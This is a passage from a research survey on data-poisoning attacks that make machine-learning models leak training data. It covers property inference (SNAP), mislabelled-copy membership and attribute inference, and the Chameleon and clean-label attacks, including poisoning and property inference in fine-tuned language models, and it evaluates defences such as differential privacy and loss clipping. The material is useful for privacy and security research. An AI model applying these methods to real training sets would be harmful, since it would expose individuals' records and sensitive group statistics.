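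On Adult, a smaller census dataset, the attack could determine with 96% accuracy whether women in sales made up 1% or 3.5% of the records, using 0.4% poison. Larger groups needed about 5% poison for an accuracy above 90%. Chaudhari and colleagues reduced this amount by poisoning only records from a smaller group within the larger one. To measure the share of white men, they limited the poison to records of white men who had never married, which cut the amount needed for 90% accuracy from 5% to 1%. This method relies on the smaller group being a steady fraction of the larger one.

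The SNAP paper also compares its attack with the 2021 one. Each attack had to tell whether women made up 30% or 50% of the census records, at a 3% poisoning rate. SNAP was right 91% of the time and the older attack 57%. SNAP took 13.6 seconds and the older attack 768.2, about 56.5 times as long.

SNAP's speed-up is credible because it trains far fewer models, but its accuracy advantage is less certain. Chase and colleagues had reported 99% accuracy for their attack at the same poisoning rate, on a similar task with shares of 40% and 60%. Their code wasn't public, so Chaudhari and colleagues rebuilt it with their help, and the two sets of experiments differed in several settings. SNAP also had access to confidence scores in this test, which the older attack does not use. In a fairer comparison, where both attacks received only labels, SNAP was still more accurate, at 98% versus 70% for women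 and 100% versus 97% for Black people. However, the researchers had chosen the poisoning rates in that comparison to suit SNAP.

Attacks without poisoning give a sense of what poisoning adds. In *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025), a conventional shadow-model attack on the same census data was 51% accurate at telling a 30% share from a 50% share for sex, and 86% accurate at telling a 5% share from a 15% share for race. Poisoning matters most for statistics that unpoisoned models hardly leak.

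### Testing whether a group is present, and how large it is

If t₀ is zero, the attacker is testing whether the training set contains anyone from a group at all. This takes very little poison, since a set with no honest records about the group has nothing to counteract a few false ones. With eight poisoned records, Chaudhari and colleagues could tell with at least 95% accuracy whether a training set included people from Germany, people in protective services or people of Cuban origin. Without poison, accuracy for these groups ranged from 29% to 62%.

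The attacker doesn't need to know anyone's full record, which membership inference normally requires. Property inference can still affect individuals. If only one person in a town fits a description, learning that the training set includes someone who fits it comes close to learning that the person is in it. Also in 2022, Tramèr and colleagues showed that flipped labels can reveal whether a record the attacker already holds is in the training set.

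A related attack works during training in federated learning, where participants keep their data and send model updates to a shared model over many rounds. The survey *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack in which a participant uses poison to distort how the shared model treats records with a sensitive property, to detect whether and when such records appear in the training data.

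SNAP can also estimate a share without two candidates to choose between. The attacker guesses 50%, trains two shadow models at that share, and compares their scores with those of the victim's model. If the scores don't match, the attacker moves the guess up or down, halving the remaining range each time. The search takes at most six guesses, and therefore at most 12 shadow models. On the census data it took under seven and a half minutes. An earlier method needed 20,000 models for a much coarser estimate.

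| Group | True share (%) | Estimate with no poison | Estimate with 1% poison | Estimate with 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction workers | 3.0 | 32.6 | 3.1 | – |
| Black people | 10.2 | 17.5 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| Private-sector workers | 40.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| Women | 52.1 | 30.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

The method works well on small groups but is less reliable on large ones. For private-sector workers, the estimate stayed at the initial guess of 50% until the poison reached 5%. Results for images were also mixed. SNAP was very good at inferring the share of men in the photographs used to train a smile detector. But it reached only 79% accuracy in distinguishing whether 15% or 40% of people in a set of photographs wore earrings, even with 10% poison.

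### Why differential privacy leaves aggregates exposed

Differential privacy limits the effect of a single record, but changing an aggregate means changing many records. In a training set of 1,000, raising a group's share from 10% to 25% takes 150 replacements. Each replacement can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^ε, so the bound for all 150 is e^(150ε). Even with ε = 1, this bound is too large to offer meaningful protection.

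As Chaudhari and colleagues note, differential privacy was meant to let people publish statistics about a dataset while protecting the individuals in it. The 2021 theorem also shows that any learner that is accurate enough on both honest and poisoned data will leak such statistics. Chase and colleagues therefore expected differential privacy to help only by making the model less accurate on both.

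SNAP's results agree. Chaudhari and colleagues trained models with a differentially private version of Adam, a common training method, and tried to infer the shares of two groups:

| Group whose share the attacker infers | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people (census, 4% poison) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| White men (Adult, 6% poison) | 95% | 99% | 90% | 75% |

The fall to 75% came from a model that was nearly useless for the group in question, where its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.07.

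Both of these groups are large. Differential privacy protects very small groups better, because a group with one member gets the full individual guarantee and a group with three gets a factor of e^(3ε). A small ε should therefore make the existence test less effective for groups of only a few people, but these experiments didn't cover that case.

### Defences

Chaudhari and colleagues suggest screening the training data for poisoned records and limiting each user's queries, though they tested neither defence. A query limit would have to be strict, because in one of their tests the attack reached 92% accuracy with 5% poisoning and only 100 queries.

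Another defense is for a data holder to drop records until the sensitive proportion matches a public figure, such as the share of women in the general population. Even a perfect attack then recovers only the public figure. In a data-sharing scheme, each partner could do this before sharing its data. However, the holder loses training data and has to guess which property the attacker wants to learn. This is a serious weakness against poisoning, because the attacker can pick almost any property, including one unrelated to the task.

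Most other proposed defenses alter the model, and *QuanText* (2026) observes that they mainly protect classifiers. Some have the holder train the model to forget a property or to resist a simulated attacker. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) proposes fine-tuning the model before release on data with a different mix of groups, with a penalty for treating the groups unequally. All of these defenses require the holder to know which property to protect.

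### Fine-tuned language models

Researchers have since applied property inference to language models, so far without poison. The 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, which estimated the share of female patients from invented conversations, shows that the leak depends heavily on the style of fine-tuning. When they trained Llama 3 on whole conversations, the estimates were off by only about one percentage point, so poison could hardly improve them. With just 500 generated samples, the estimates were within two points.

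Models trained only on the doctor's replies learned less about patients' sex, because patients are the ones who tend to reveal it. In one test with an older Llama model, the true share of women was 30% and the estimate was about 37 points too high, close to the 64% that the base model produced before fine-tuning. A second attack, which trains shadow models and compares how often they use words such as "ovaries", cut the error to about 11 points. Poisoning might make the most difference in this setting, if it works on language models as it does on classifiers.

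Nobody seems to have used poisoning to infer statistics of a language model's training set. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks from 2025 as the only property inference attacks shown to work on language models, and neither involves poisoning. Researchers have poisoned language models to extract individual secrets, such as Social Security numbers, as in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026).

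The defence in the 2026 study starts after fine-tuning. The holder has the model generate conversations, checks what share of the patients are women, and trains the model further, rewarding conversations with patients of the under-represented sex until the share reaches a chosen target, here 50%. For models trained on whole conversations, this raised the average error of the attack that counts invented patients from 3.5 points to between 14 and 17, slightly worse than always guessing 50%. It protected less against the word-frequency attack, whose error rose from 3.3 points to between 7 and 8. The quality of the models' answers barely changed.

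The researchers trained the defence on the same prompts that the attacker used. With new prompts, one version of the defence raised the counting attack's error only from 4.2 points to 7.6. The defence also corrects only the property the holder has chosen, by changing how often that property appears in generated text. A poisoner could tie some other property to the model's answers, and correcting the share of women would not obviously disturb that link.

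## Mislabelled copies that expose a chosen person's record, 2022

Poisoned records can also expose a particular person's record. Tramèr and colleagues studied an attacker who has a copy of someone's record and wants to know whether a model was trained on it, or who has most of a record and wants the missing part. The attacker adds a few false records to the training set, then queries the trained model. The idea comes from cryptography, where people who can alter an encrypted message have sometimes read it by watching how the receiving computer responds.

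### The game with poisoning

The researchers describe the attack as a game between the victim and the attacker. Both know what kind of data the victim collects, how the victim trains its model, and a list U of the secret's possible values.

1. The victim collects a dataset D and picks the secret z at random from U.
2. The attacker, who sees neither D nor z, sends the victim some poisoned records.
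3. The victim trains a model on D, z and the poisoned records together.
4. The attacker queries the model.
5. The attacker names a value from U and wins if it is z.

Without step 2, this is the ordinary game researchers use to define privacy attacks. The list U determines the type of attack. For membership inference, U has two entries, the target record and an empty entry. For attribute inference, U contains one version of the record for each value of the unknown feature. For stealing a card number, U contains every possible card number.

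The poisoned records need not be hidden. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know how severe the leak could be, and left disguising the poison to later work.

### Why correct copies of the target fail

Adding many correctly labelled copies of the target record makes it harder for the attacker to tell whether the victim's data also contained it. The model memorizes the record from the attacker's copies either way, so if the attacker has added ten, an eleventh from the victim changes almost nothing.

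The attacker needs to raise the target's influence, which is how much including the target in the training data changes the trained model. High confidence on the target doesn't help the attacker if the model would be just as confident without training on it.

### A proof with three neighbours

Tramèr and colleagues prove that poisoning can make membership inference perfect against nearest-neighbour classifiers, a simple kind of model that stores its training records instead of learning weights. The classifier labels each new input by a majority vote among the k most similar records.

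In an example with k = 3, the target is a photograph correctly labelled "cat". The attacker adds three records: an exact copy labelled "cat", an exact copy labelled "dog", and a very slightly altered copy labelled "dog". The proof assumes that no other photograph in the training set is as close to the target as the altered copy. The attacker then asks the model to label the target.

| Is the target in the training set? | The three nearest records | Answer |
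|---|---|---|
| Yes | Target (cat), exact copy (cat), exact copy (dog) | Cat |
| No | Exact copy (cat), exact copy (dog), altered copy (dog) | Dog |

The votes of the two exact copies cancel out, so the target casts the deciding vote if it is in the training set. If it isn't, the altered copy takes its place and votes for the wrong label. The model gives the right answer exactly when the victim trained on the target. For a larger odd k, the attacker adds k − 1 exact copies, half of them mislabelled, and one altered copy.

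Poisoning is sometimes the only way to get this information. If the target sits in the middle of a dense cluster of other cats, removing it changes no vote on any possible input, so an attacker who only queries the unpoisoned model can do no better than guess at random whether the target was in the training data. By adding three false records, the attacker can find out with certainty.

A second proof covers linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with the straight boundary that leaves the widest gap. The boundary's position depends only on the records closest to it, so most records have no effect on it. The attacker places a false record of the opposite class right beside the target. If the target is in the training set, the boundary must pass between the two records, which makes the gap narrower than it would be without the target. The attacker can measure this difference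 by querying the model. The method works only for targets on the outer edge of their class, although almost every record is on the edge when records have many features. It also assumes that the attacker knows the whole training set apart from the target, so it is more an illustration than a practical threat.

### Mislabelled copies in a neural network

No single training example decides a neural network's prediction, and two training runs on the same data give different models. In principle, an attacker could search for the poison that best distinguishes models trained with the target record from models trained without it. Tramèr and colleagues considered that search daunting and designed the poison by hand.

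Outliers are the easiest records to attack, because a model usually misclassifies a strange record unless it has trained on it. The attacker can't alter the target x, which has the correct label y, but can add several copies of x with a wrong label y′ to the training data. This is known as label flipping. The model learns that x belongs to class y′, so the victim's correctly labelled record, if there is one, looks like the mistake.

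Mislabelled copies raise the target's influence because of the loss function. A classifier computes a raw score for each category and turns the scores into probabilities. With the loss −log p, where p is the probability given to a record's label, each training step on the record raises that label's raw score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. If the model already gives the right label a probability of 99.99%, 1 − p is 0.0001, and the record hardly matters. If mislabelled copies have driven the probability down to 2%, 1 − p is 0.98, nearly ten thousand times as much.

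A rough estimate of the effect comes from assuming that the model simply reproduces the labels it has seen for this exact image. With r mislabelled copies, it gives the correct label a probability of 1/(r + 1) if the victim's record is in the training set, and zero if not. With 16 copies, these probabilities are about 6% and 0%.

Real networks behave similarly, though less neatly. One of the test images showed a ship. Before poisoning, models that had trained on it gave "ship" a probability between 99.99% and 100%, and models that hadn't gave it between 99.98% and 100%, too similar to tell the two groups apart reliably. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training data, the ranges were 0.4% to 28.5% for models that had trained on the image and 0% to 2.4% for the others. Any value above 2.4% therefore indicated that the model had trained on the image.

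### Results on two sets of photographs

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training photographs, in 10 and 100 categories respectively. The researchers trained 128 models per dataset, each on a random half of the photographs. They chose 250 targets at random and added 1 to 16 mislabelled copies of each, giving all copies of a target the same wrong label. Each model served in turn as the victim's model, with the other 127 as shadow models for the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues. The shadow models were also trained on the mislabelled copies so that they would resemble the victim's model.

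| Dataset | Poisoned? | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate | False-positive rate when the attack finds half the members |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 7% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 59% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 22% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 69% | 0.025% |

The attack reached 59% with eight copies per target, or 0.03% of the 25,000 photographs in each model's training set. Even one copy multiplied the CIFAR-10 true-positive rate by 1.75.

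At these rates, poisoning makes a single accusation of membership much more credible. If 1% of the candidates are members and the false-positive rate stays at 0.1%, about 86% of the accusations in the poisoned CIFAR-10 attack are correct, compared with about 41% without poisoning.

The experiment attacked 250 targets at once to save computing time. The training set therefore held up to 4,000 mislabelled photographs alongside 25,000 real ones, and accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. An attacker with one target would need so few mislabelled photographs that any loss of accuracy would probably be too small to notice. The simultaneous attacks may also have strengthened each other, but the researchers got similar results with 50 targets, and photographs they had not targeted were as safe as before.

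A bigger doubt is whether the results extend to other kinds of model. The victims' networks were trained from scratch with common measures against overfitting. The unpoisoned attack is much weaker against the more carefully trained models that Jebreel and Sánchez studied, and neither paper tested whether mislabelled copies would make up the difference. Jebreel and Sánchez also found that the attack's success closely follows the ratio between a model's loss on new records and its loss on training records, and they suggest using this ratio as an easily computed warning sign. The ratio is averaged over the whole dataset, so a targeted attack with eight false records would hardly change it.

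### What the attacker needs to know

The choice of wrong label matters little, provided that every copy has the same one. A random wrong label worked slightly better than either the most plausible or the least plausible one. But giving each copy a different wrong label made the attack do worse at low false-positive rates than using no poison at all. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a model trained on such copies spreads its probability almost evenly over the categories, and the victim's one record barely shifts it. The rough count above would not have predicted this, because the victim's record would still be the only one with the correct label, so the count should not be relied on much beyond the main attack.

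More elaborate poison also did worse than plain mislabelled duplicates, in tests with eight copies per target. The researchers tried adding noise to the copies, rotating and shifting them, and retouching them so that a model would assign especially high confidence to the right label. This result helps a careful data holder, who can search for identical images, particularly ones that appear under two different labels.

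An attacker may not have the exact record the victim used. To test this case, the researchers matched each target with the most similar other photograph in CIFAR-10, often the same object from another angle or at another scale. The attacker poisoned the model with mislabelled copies of this lookalike and then queried it, while the victim trained only on the real target. With four copies, the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6. An attacker could therefore learn something about a photograph they have never seen if they have a similar enough one.

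Poisoning also removes most of the need for shadow models, which an attacker trains to estimate what confidence to expect for each record. Without poison, an attack with one cut-off for all records found 0.1% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, no better than chance. With 16 mislabelled copies per target, confidence on every target dropped into roughly the same range, and the same attack found 43%. This makes the attack far more practical against large models, because adding 16 records to the training data may cost almost nothing, while training even one shadow model of that size may cost more than an attacker can afford.

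The attacker needs confidence scores. In *Chameleon*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023) added the same poison to an attack that sees only the predicted label, and its true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell to zero. The models often mislabelled the target whether or not they had trained on it.

### Filling in a missing attribute

The attack on attributes works the same way. Suppose the attacker knows everything in a person's census record except their sex, and the record shows that they earn less than $50,000. The attacker adds equal numbers of female and male copies of the record to the training data, all labelled as earning more than $50,000. The model then predicts a high income for both versions. If the person is a woman, training on her real record moves the model towards the correct label more for the female version than for the male one. The attacker compares the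 model's losses on the two versions, using shadow models to judge what difference to expect.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on Adult, a census dataset of 48,842 people, with a small network that predicted who earned over $50,000. The attack tried to infer whether each of 500 targets was a man or a woman. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that 0.1% of the men were misclassified as women, an earlier attack without poisoning identified 1% of the women. The new attack, with 16 poisoned copies per person, identified 30%. To identify half of the women, the earlier attack had to misclassify 39% of the men, while the new one had to misclassify 1.2%.

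Those figures need to be compared with guessing from population statistics, so the researchers trained a network to predict sex from the other features, using everyone in the dataset except the 500 targets. This imputation baseline doesn't use the victim's model, yet it beat the unpoisoned attack. There was therefore no sign that access to an unpoisoned model leaked anything about the targets beyond what population statistics suggest. Jayaraman and Evans tested the same earlier attack on other data and found that, in three of four settings, it was less accurate than always guessing the most common value.

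Without poisoning, the attack did no better than a statistical baseline. With four or more poisoned copies, it beat the baseline, and the extra success has to come from the targets' own records. The poisoned attack therefore reveals facts about individuals.

Despite the 30-fold rise, poisoning helps an attacker be sure about only a few people and is of little use for guessing about everyone. When the researchers hid whether people were married instead of their sex, poisoning raised the true-positive rate from 4% to 18% at the same strict setting. But once the attacker accepted a false-positive rate above 5%, the imputation baseline did better than every attack, poisoned or not.

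The experiment also used a large amount of poison, with 16 copies for each of 500 people adding 8,000 false records to about 24,400 real ones. The researchers had repeated the photograph experiment with fewer targets to check that the attacks weren't reinforcing each other, but they report no such check for the Adult dataset.

### Records that a model reads but never trains on

Mislabelled copies can also expose private records in some models that never train on them, such as tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained to make predictions from tables. The user gives the model a set of labelled records and a new case, and it predicts the new case's label without changing any weights. The private records are in the model's input, so they can still leak through its answers.

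Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *TabPATE*, attacked one of these models, TabPFN, on five datasets. The attacker added mislabelled copies of a target to the labelled records and then applied the likelihood-ratio attack. With 20 copies, the average true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 17.3% to 75.4%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the unpoisoned average as 9.9%, but 17.3% is what its figures for the five datasets add up to.)

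| Dataset | No poison | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit applicants | 4.7% | 61.4% | 85.5% | 99.8% |
| Diabetes patients | 6.6% | 9.1% | 55.5% | 98.2% |
| Blood donors | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 15.0% |

For blood donors, a little poison made the attack less effective at this strict setting, and even 20 mislabelled copies exposed only a minority of the donors. How much poison an attacker needs evidently depends on the data.

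The paper's defence splits the private records among many copies of the model, has them vote on the labels of invented records, adds noise to the votes, and releases only the invented records with their labels. The result satisfies differential privacy. With ε = 10, average balanced accuracy fell from 76.7% to 71.2%, and the likelihood-ratio attack did barely better than chance. But that test did not include poisoning, and at ε = 10 the privacy guarantee does not limit an attack's true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. With ε = 1, the guarantee limits the true-positive rate to about 2.7%, but balanced accuracy was only 55.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

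### Limiting the pull of a single record

The attack depends on the victim's record having a large loss and therefore a strong influence on the model. Tramèr and colleagues tried to defend against it with loss clipping, which scales any example's loss above a limit C down to C. With C = 1, clipping applies whenever the model gives the correct label a probability below 37%. A record whose correct label gets a probability of 2% would have a loss of 3.9, so clipping would cut its influence to about a quarter. Loss clipping takes less computation than DP-SGD because it rescales one number per example instead of a whole gradient.

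On CIFAR-10, clipping with C = 1 made the poisoning much less effective. One mislabelled copy still helped the attacker a little, but further copies hurt the attack at low false-positive rates because the real record could no longer counteract them. The ordinary attack without poison worked almost as well as before, so moderate clipping removes most of the attacker's extra advantage but leaves the original leak in place.

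The researchers then lowered the limit to 0.001, which affects any record whose correct label has a probability below 99.9%. The unpoisoned attack then did little better than chance. The model's accuracy fell from 91% to 87%, about 45% more errors. Poisoning also became useful again, making the attack up to three times as successful as the unpoisoned one. Moderate clipping did nothing against a variant in the same paper that poisons half the training data to expose all the other records at once.

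Differential privacy is a firmer defence because its guarantee also covers poisoned datasets. Ignoring δ, an attack can find 59% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% only if e^ε is at least 590, or ε is at least about 6.4. If a model is trained correctly with a smaller ε, no attack can reach that rate, whatever data the attacker adds.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, point out that nobody could yet combine guarantees of that strength with high accuracy on data such as CIFAR-10. They compared five defences that offer no guarantee with a version of DP-SGD tuned for accuracy, which added too little noise for a meaningful guarantee. All six models classified at least 88% of images correctly. The weak DP-SGD protected the most exposed records best against attacks adapted to each defence. The study didn't include poisoned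 copies, but it tested most of the defences on mislabelled records, and a poisoned target is much like a mislabelled record in training. A data holder who can't accept the loss of accuracy that comes with a meaningful guarantee may therefore still get some protection from DP-SGD with weaker noise.

### Typical records lose their protection

Before this attack, the records that researchers found to be at risk were mostly outliers. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure how uneven the risk is. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the likelihood-ratio attack found 4% of members across the whole dataset, but it recognised the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The images at greatest risk included people labelled "truck", a bird on a car and a boat on land. Someone with an ordinary record could reasonably assume that an attacker would learn nothing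 about them.

Tramèr and colleagues tested that assumption on the 5% of CIFAR-10 images on which the ordinary attack succeeded least often. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the attack found 0.1% of the members among them, no better than chance. With four mislabelled copies of each image, it found 43%. This is a 430-fold increase, but the 43% is more informative because the multiple depends heavily on the low starting rate. Poisoning made little difference for the 5% of images that were already most exposed, because the ordinary attack found 73% of the members among them.

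Whether a record is typical depends on the other records in the dataset, which other people can change. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues showed this in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), without any attacker interfering in the training. They removed the 5,000 most exposed images from CIFAR-10 and retrained. From the earlier results, they expected the membership-inference attack to find 0.1% of members among the remaining images at a 0.01% false-positive rate. It found 0.6%, because some images that had been safe became outliers. A person can therefore become easier to identify because strangers had their data deleted. An attacker can use poisoning to cause the same change deliberately, for a person of their choice.

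This affects how data holders should test their models. Tramèr and colleagues warn that an audit with ordinary canaries may underestimate the danger to anyone a poisoner has targeted, and that worst-case tests may be more accurate for most people. The worst case can be measured with far fewer than 20,000 models. Aerni and colleagues came close to the 99.9% figure with 64 models and 500 randomly mislabelled images, while a test on the 500 most exposed natural images gave only 63%.

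## Poisoning without a known target, wrong labels or confidence scores, 2022 to 2025

An attacker who uses mislabelled copies must have the target's record or a very similar one, get wrongly labelled records into the training set, and see the model's confidence scores. Researchers have since removed these requirements one by one, but the resulting attacks identify fewer members than the original attack did.

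### Exposing everyone in a partner's data

Tramèr and colleagues also considered two hospitals that pool their records to train one model. One is malicious and wants to know whose records the other contributed. It has no particular patients in mind when it prepares its data, so it can't make mislabelled copies of their records.

Instead, the attacker collects ordinary records of the same kind and gives them all the same randomly chosen label. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker could label 12,500 photographs "frog" whatever they show, while the victim contributes 12,500 correctly labelled ones. The victim's correctly labelled ships then look like exceptions, as in the targeted attack.

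At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 16% of the victim's photographs, compared with 9% without poison. To find half of them, the attacker had to misidentify 24% of non-members as members without poison, but only 3% with it. The most exposed photographs were hardly affected. Among the safest 5%, the true-positive rate at the 0.1% false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 3.7%, whereas four mislabelled copies of each target had raised it to 43%. The untargeted attacker thus supplies half the training set and gains less per person than a targeted attacker, but the attack covers everyone.

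Giving all the poison the same label worked best on both CIFAR datasets, but random wrong labels did slightly better on Texas hospital data. Tramèr and colleagues also tried photographs from other datasets and pure noise images, but neither worked as well as mislabelled photographs like the victim's.

### Why secure computation does not prevent it

Anyone who inspected the pooled data would notice that more than half of it had the same label, but the hospitals may have agreed not to let anyone inspect it. Secure multiparty computation uses cryptography to compute a result from several parties' data without any party seeing the others' data. In the classic example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without revealing their wealth.

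The methods guarantee that the parties learn nothing beyond the agreed output. That output is a single bit for the millionaires but a neural network for the hospitals, and nobody has a good estimate of how much a network reveals about its training data. The malicious hospital can also make the network reveal more while following every step of the protocol, because the protocol accepts whatever data the hospital enters. Chase and colleagues had raised the same problem for aggregate facts, and this attack extends it to individual patients.

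Secure computation still stops the hospitals from reading each other's files. They could limit what the finished model reveals by training it with differential privacy inside the protocol. Loss clipping is a poor substitute, because moderate clipping does nothing against this attack, and strict clipping combined with this much poisoned data severely reduced the model's accuracy.

### Poison with correct labels

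Companies that collect pictures from the web often have people label them, or use software to remove mislabelled ones. In *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) therefore developed a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned picture has a correct label, as well as a simpler dirty-label attack, which uses wrong labels. Both attacks target a whole category, such as all the airplanes in the training set.

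In the dirty-label attack, the attacker gives each of their own airplane photographs a random wrong label. The model then can't tell the victim's airplanes from the poison by their general look, so it has to learn details of individual photographs.

The clean-label attack exploits a common shortcut. The victim downloads a pretrained network and uses most of it, unchanged, as a feature extractor, which turns each picture into a list of numbers. The victim then trains only a small classifier on those numbers. The attacker prepares each poisoned picture as follows:

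1. Choose a photograph of an airplane and one from another category, such as a dog.
2. Change the dog's pixels slightly until the extractor gives nearly the same numbers for it as for the airplane.
3. Submit the altered picture with the label "dog".

Step 2 is an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖g(x′) − g(airplane)‖, with every pixel value of x′ within 16/255 of the dog's

Here g is the extractor, x′ is the altered picture, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. A person checking the data sees a dog labelled "dog", but the classifier receives the features of an airplane labelled "dog". The effect is close to that of the dirty-label attack.

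Chen and colleagues tested both attacks with five feature extractors on five datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, another set of everyday photographs (STL-10), celebrity faces (CelebA) and tissue scans that may show cancer (PatchCamelyon). The table gives the results for the Xception extractor. The attacker added data equal to 10% of the honest data for the first three datasets and 50% for the last two, which have only two categories. In the last three columns, random guessing would find 1%.

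| Dataset | AUC, no poison | AUC, dirty-label | AUC, clean-label | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate, no poison | Same, dirty-label | Same, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 1.2% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.2% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| STL-10 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.5% | 6.8% | 3.9% |
| CelebA | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 1.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
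| PatchCamelyon | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.2% | 2.1% | 1.7% |

The attacks identify few people with confidence, even though their AUC figures look alarming. Those figures come from a simple membership test with one cut-off for all records. Chen and colleagues also ran the likelihood-ratio attack on CIFAR-10. Poison raised its AUC with every extractor, but the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate stayed below 1% with or without poison, which is worse than guessing. The researchers conclude that poisoning also increases the risk under this stronger test, but this is true only of the average risk.

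The clean-label attack also requires the attacker to know which extractor the victim uses, and it fails if the victim fine-tunes the extractor too. With one fine-tuned extractor, the AUC was 0.62 both with and without clean-label poison, because the extractor learned to represent the altered dogs as dogs. Dirty-label poison raised it to 0.96. The attacker's pictures also need to resemble the victim's. Poisoning CIFAR-10 models with mislabelled pictures from STL-10 raised the AUC by less than 0.07.

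Ordinary precautions against overfitting worked well. With an extractor called ResNet50, the dirty-label attack had an AUC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | AUC under dirty-label attack | Accuracy of the poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 83% |
| Stopping training early | 0.57 | 85% |
| Penalty on large weights | 0.52 | 81% |
| DP-SGD, ε about 3 | 0.53 | 74% |

A penalty on large weights may not give the same protection against mislabelled copies of a single record. The targeted attack by Tramèr and colleagues succeeded against networks trained with such a penalty, though perhaps a weaker one.

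### When the attacker sees only the predicted label

A bank may tell loan applicants only whether it has approved them. Withholding confidence scores seems like an easy defence, and it defeats the original poisoning method because the label alone rarely reveals whether the model trained on the target. The model usually mislabels a heavily poisoned target whether or not it trained on it, and without poison it usually labels the target correctly either way.

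The attacker needs just enough poison for the model to label the target correctly only if it trained on it. The right amount differs from one target to the next, so Chaudhari and colleagues designed their Chameleon attack to find it for each target:

1. The attacker trains eight shadow models without the target and notes the average probability they give to its correct label.
2. If the average is above 15%, the attacker adds one mislabelled copy and trains new shadow models. This repeats until the average falls to 15% or the attacker reaches a preset maximum.
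3. The attacker makes many slightly altered versions of the target, and keeps 64 that the shadow models treat much like the original.
4. Once the victim has trained its model, the attacker submits these versions and counts how many the model labels correctly. A high count suggests that the target was in the training set.

The second step needs no shadow models trained on the target. As the poison accumulates, the probability of the target's correct label falls more slowly in models that trained on the target, so the other models start misclassifying it first.

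On average, targets needed 3.5 copies on GTSRB (a set of traffic-sign photographs), 1.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100, where many needed none. Attacking 500 targets at once lowered the victim's accuracy by less than two percentage points. For comparison, the researchers ran an earlier label-only attack, which measures how much a picture must change before the model's answer does.

| Dataset | Earlier attack, 0.1% false positives | Chameleon, 0.1% false positives | Earlier attack, 1% false positives | Chameleon, 1% false positives |
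|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 0.04% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08% | 8.3% | 1.3% | 22.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02% | 29.6% | 3.6% | 52.5% |

Most of the gain comes from choosing the number of copies separately for each target. On CIFAR-10, the attack found only 8.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate when it used the best fixed number for all targets.

Withholding scores still helps the victim a good deal. At the same false-positive rate on CIFAR-10, an attacker with scores and eight mislabelled copies per target found 91.4% of members, about four times as many as Chameleon. An attacker with scores but no poison found 16.2%, fewer than Chameleon found without scores.

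Jebreel and Sánchez found models that start from a pretrained network harder to attack. Chaudhari and colleagues tested Chameleon on one such model, a large image model that they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The attack found 29.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, more than against the smaller networks trained from scratch. However, the fine-tuning ran for 70 passes over the data, and a shorter run might leak less.

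### A theory of too much poison

Chaudhari and colleagues also worked out how well any label-only attack could do in a simplified model of training. They assume that training picks a model at random, and that each additional mistake on the training data makes a model r times less likely to be picked. With C categories and k mislabelled copies of the target, the probability that the model labels the target correctly is

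1 / (r^(k−1) + 1 + (C − 2)/r) if the target is in the training set

1 / (r^k + C − 1) if it is not

Both probabilities shrink as k grows. A little poison makes a correct answer strong evidence of membership, but with too much, the model almost never answers correctly, so the attacker rarely gets that evidence.

In an invented example with ten categories and r = 10, the best possible attack at a 5% false-positive rate finds 26% of members with no poison, 34% with one mislabelled copy, 12% with two and 6% with three. Chameleon's results on CIFAR-10 rose and fell in a similar way. The theory is less realistic without poison, because it assumes that only the target and its copies affect the answer. Under that assumption, a model that has never seen the target has a one-in-ten chance of labelling it correctly, whereas real models usually label it correctly.

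### Defending models that return only labels

DP-SGD sharply reduced Chameleon's success at low false-positive rates, even when the formal privacy guarantee was too weak to mean much. On CIFAR-10, the attack's true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 22.6% to 6.1% with ε = 100, and to zero with ε = 50. But model accuracy dropped from 84.3% to about 57% in both cases, and to 49.4% with ε = 4. Models that classify so poorly have probably memorized little about any one photograph, which may explain part of the drop in the attack's success.

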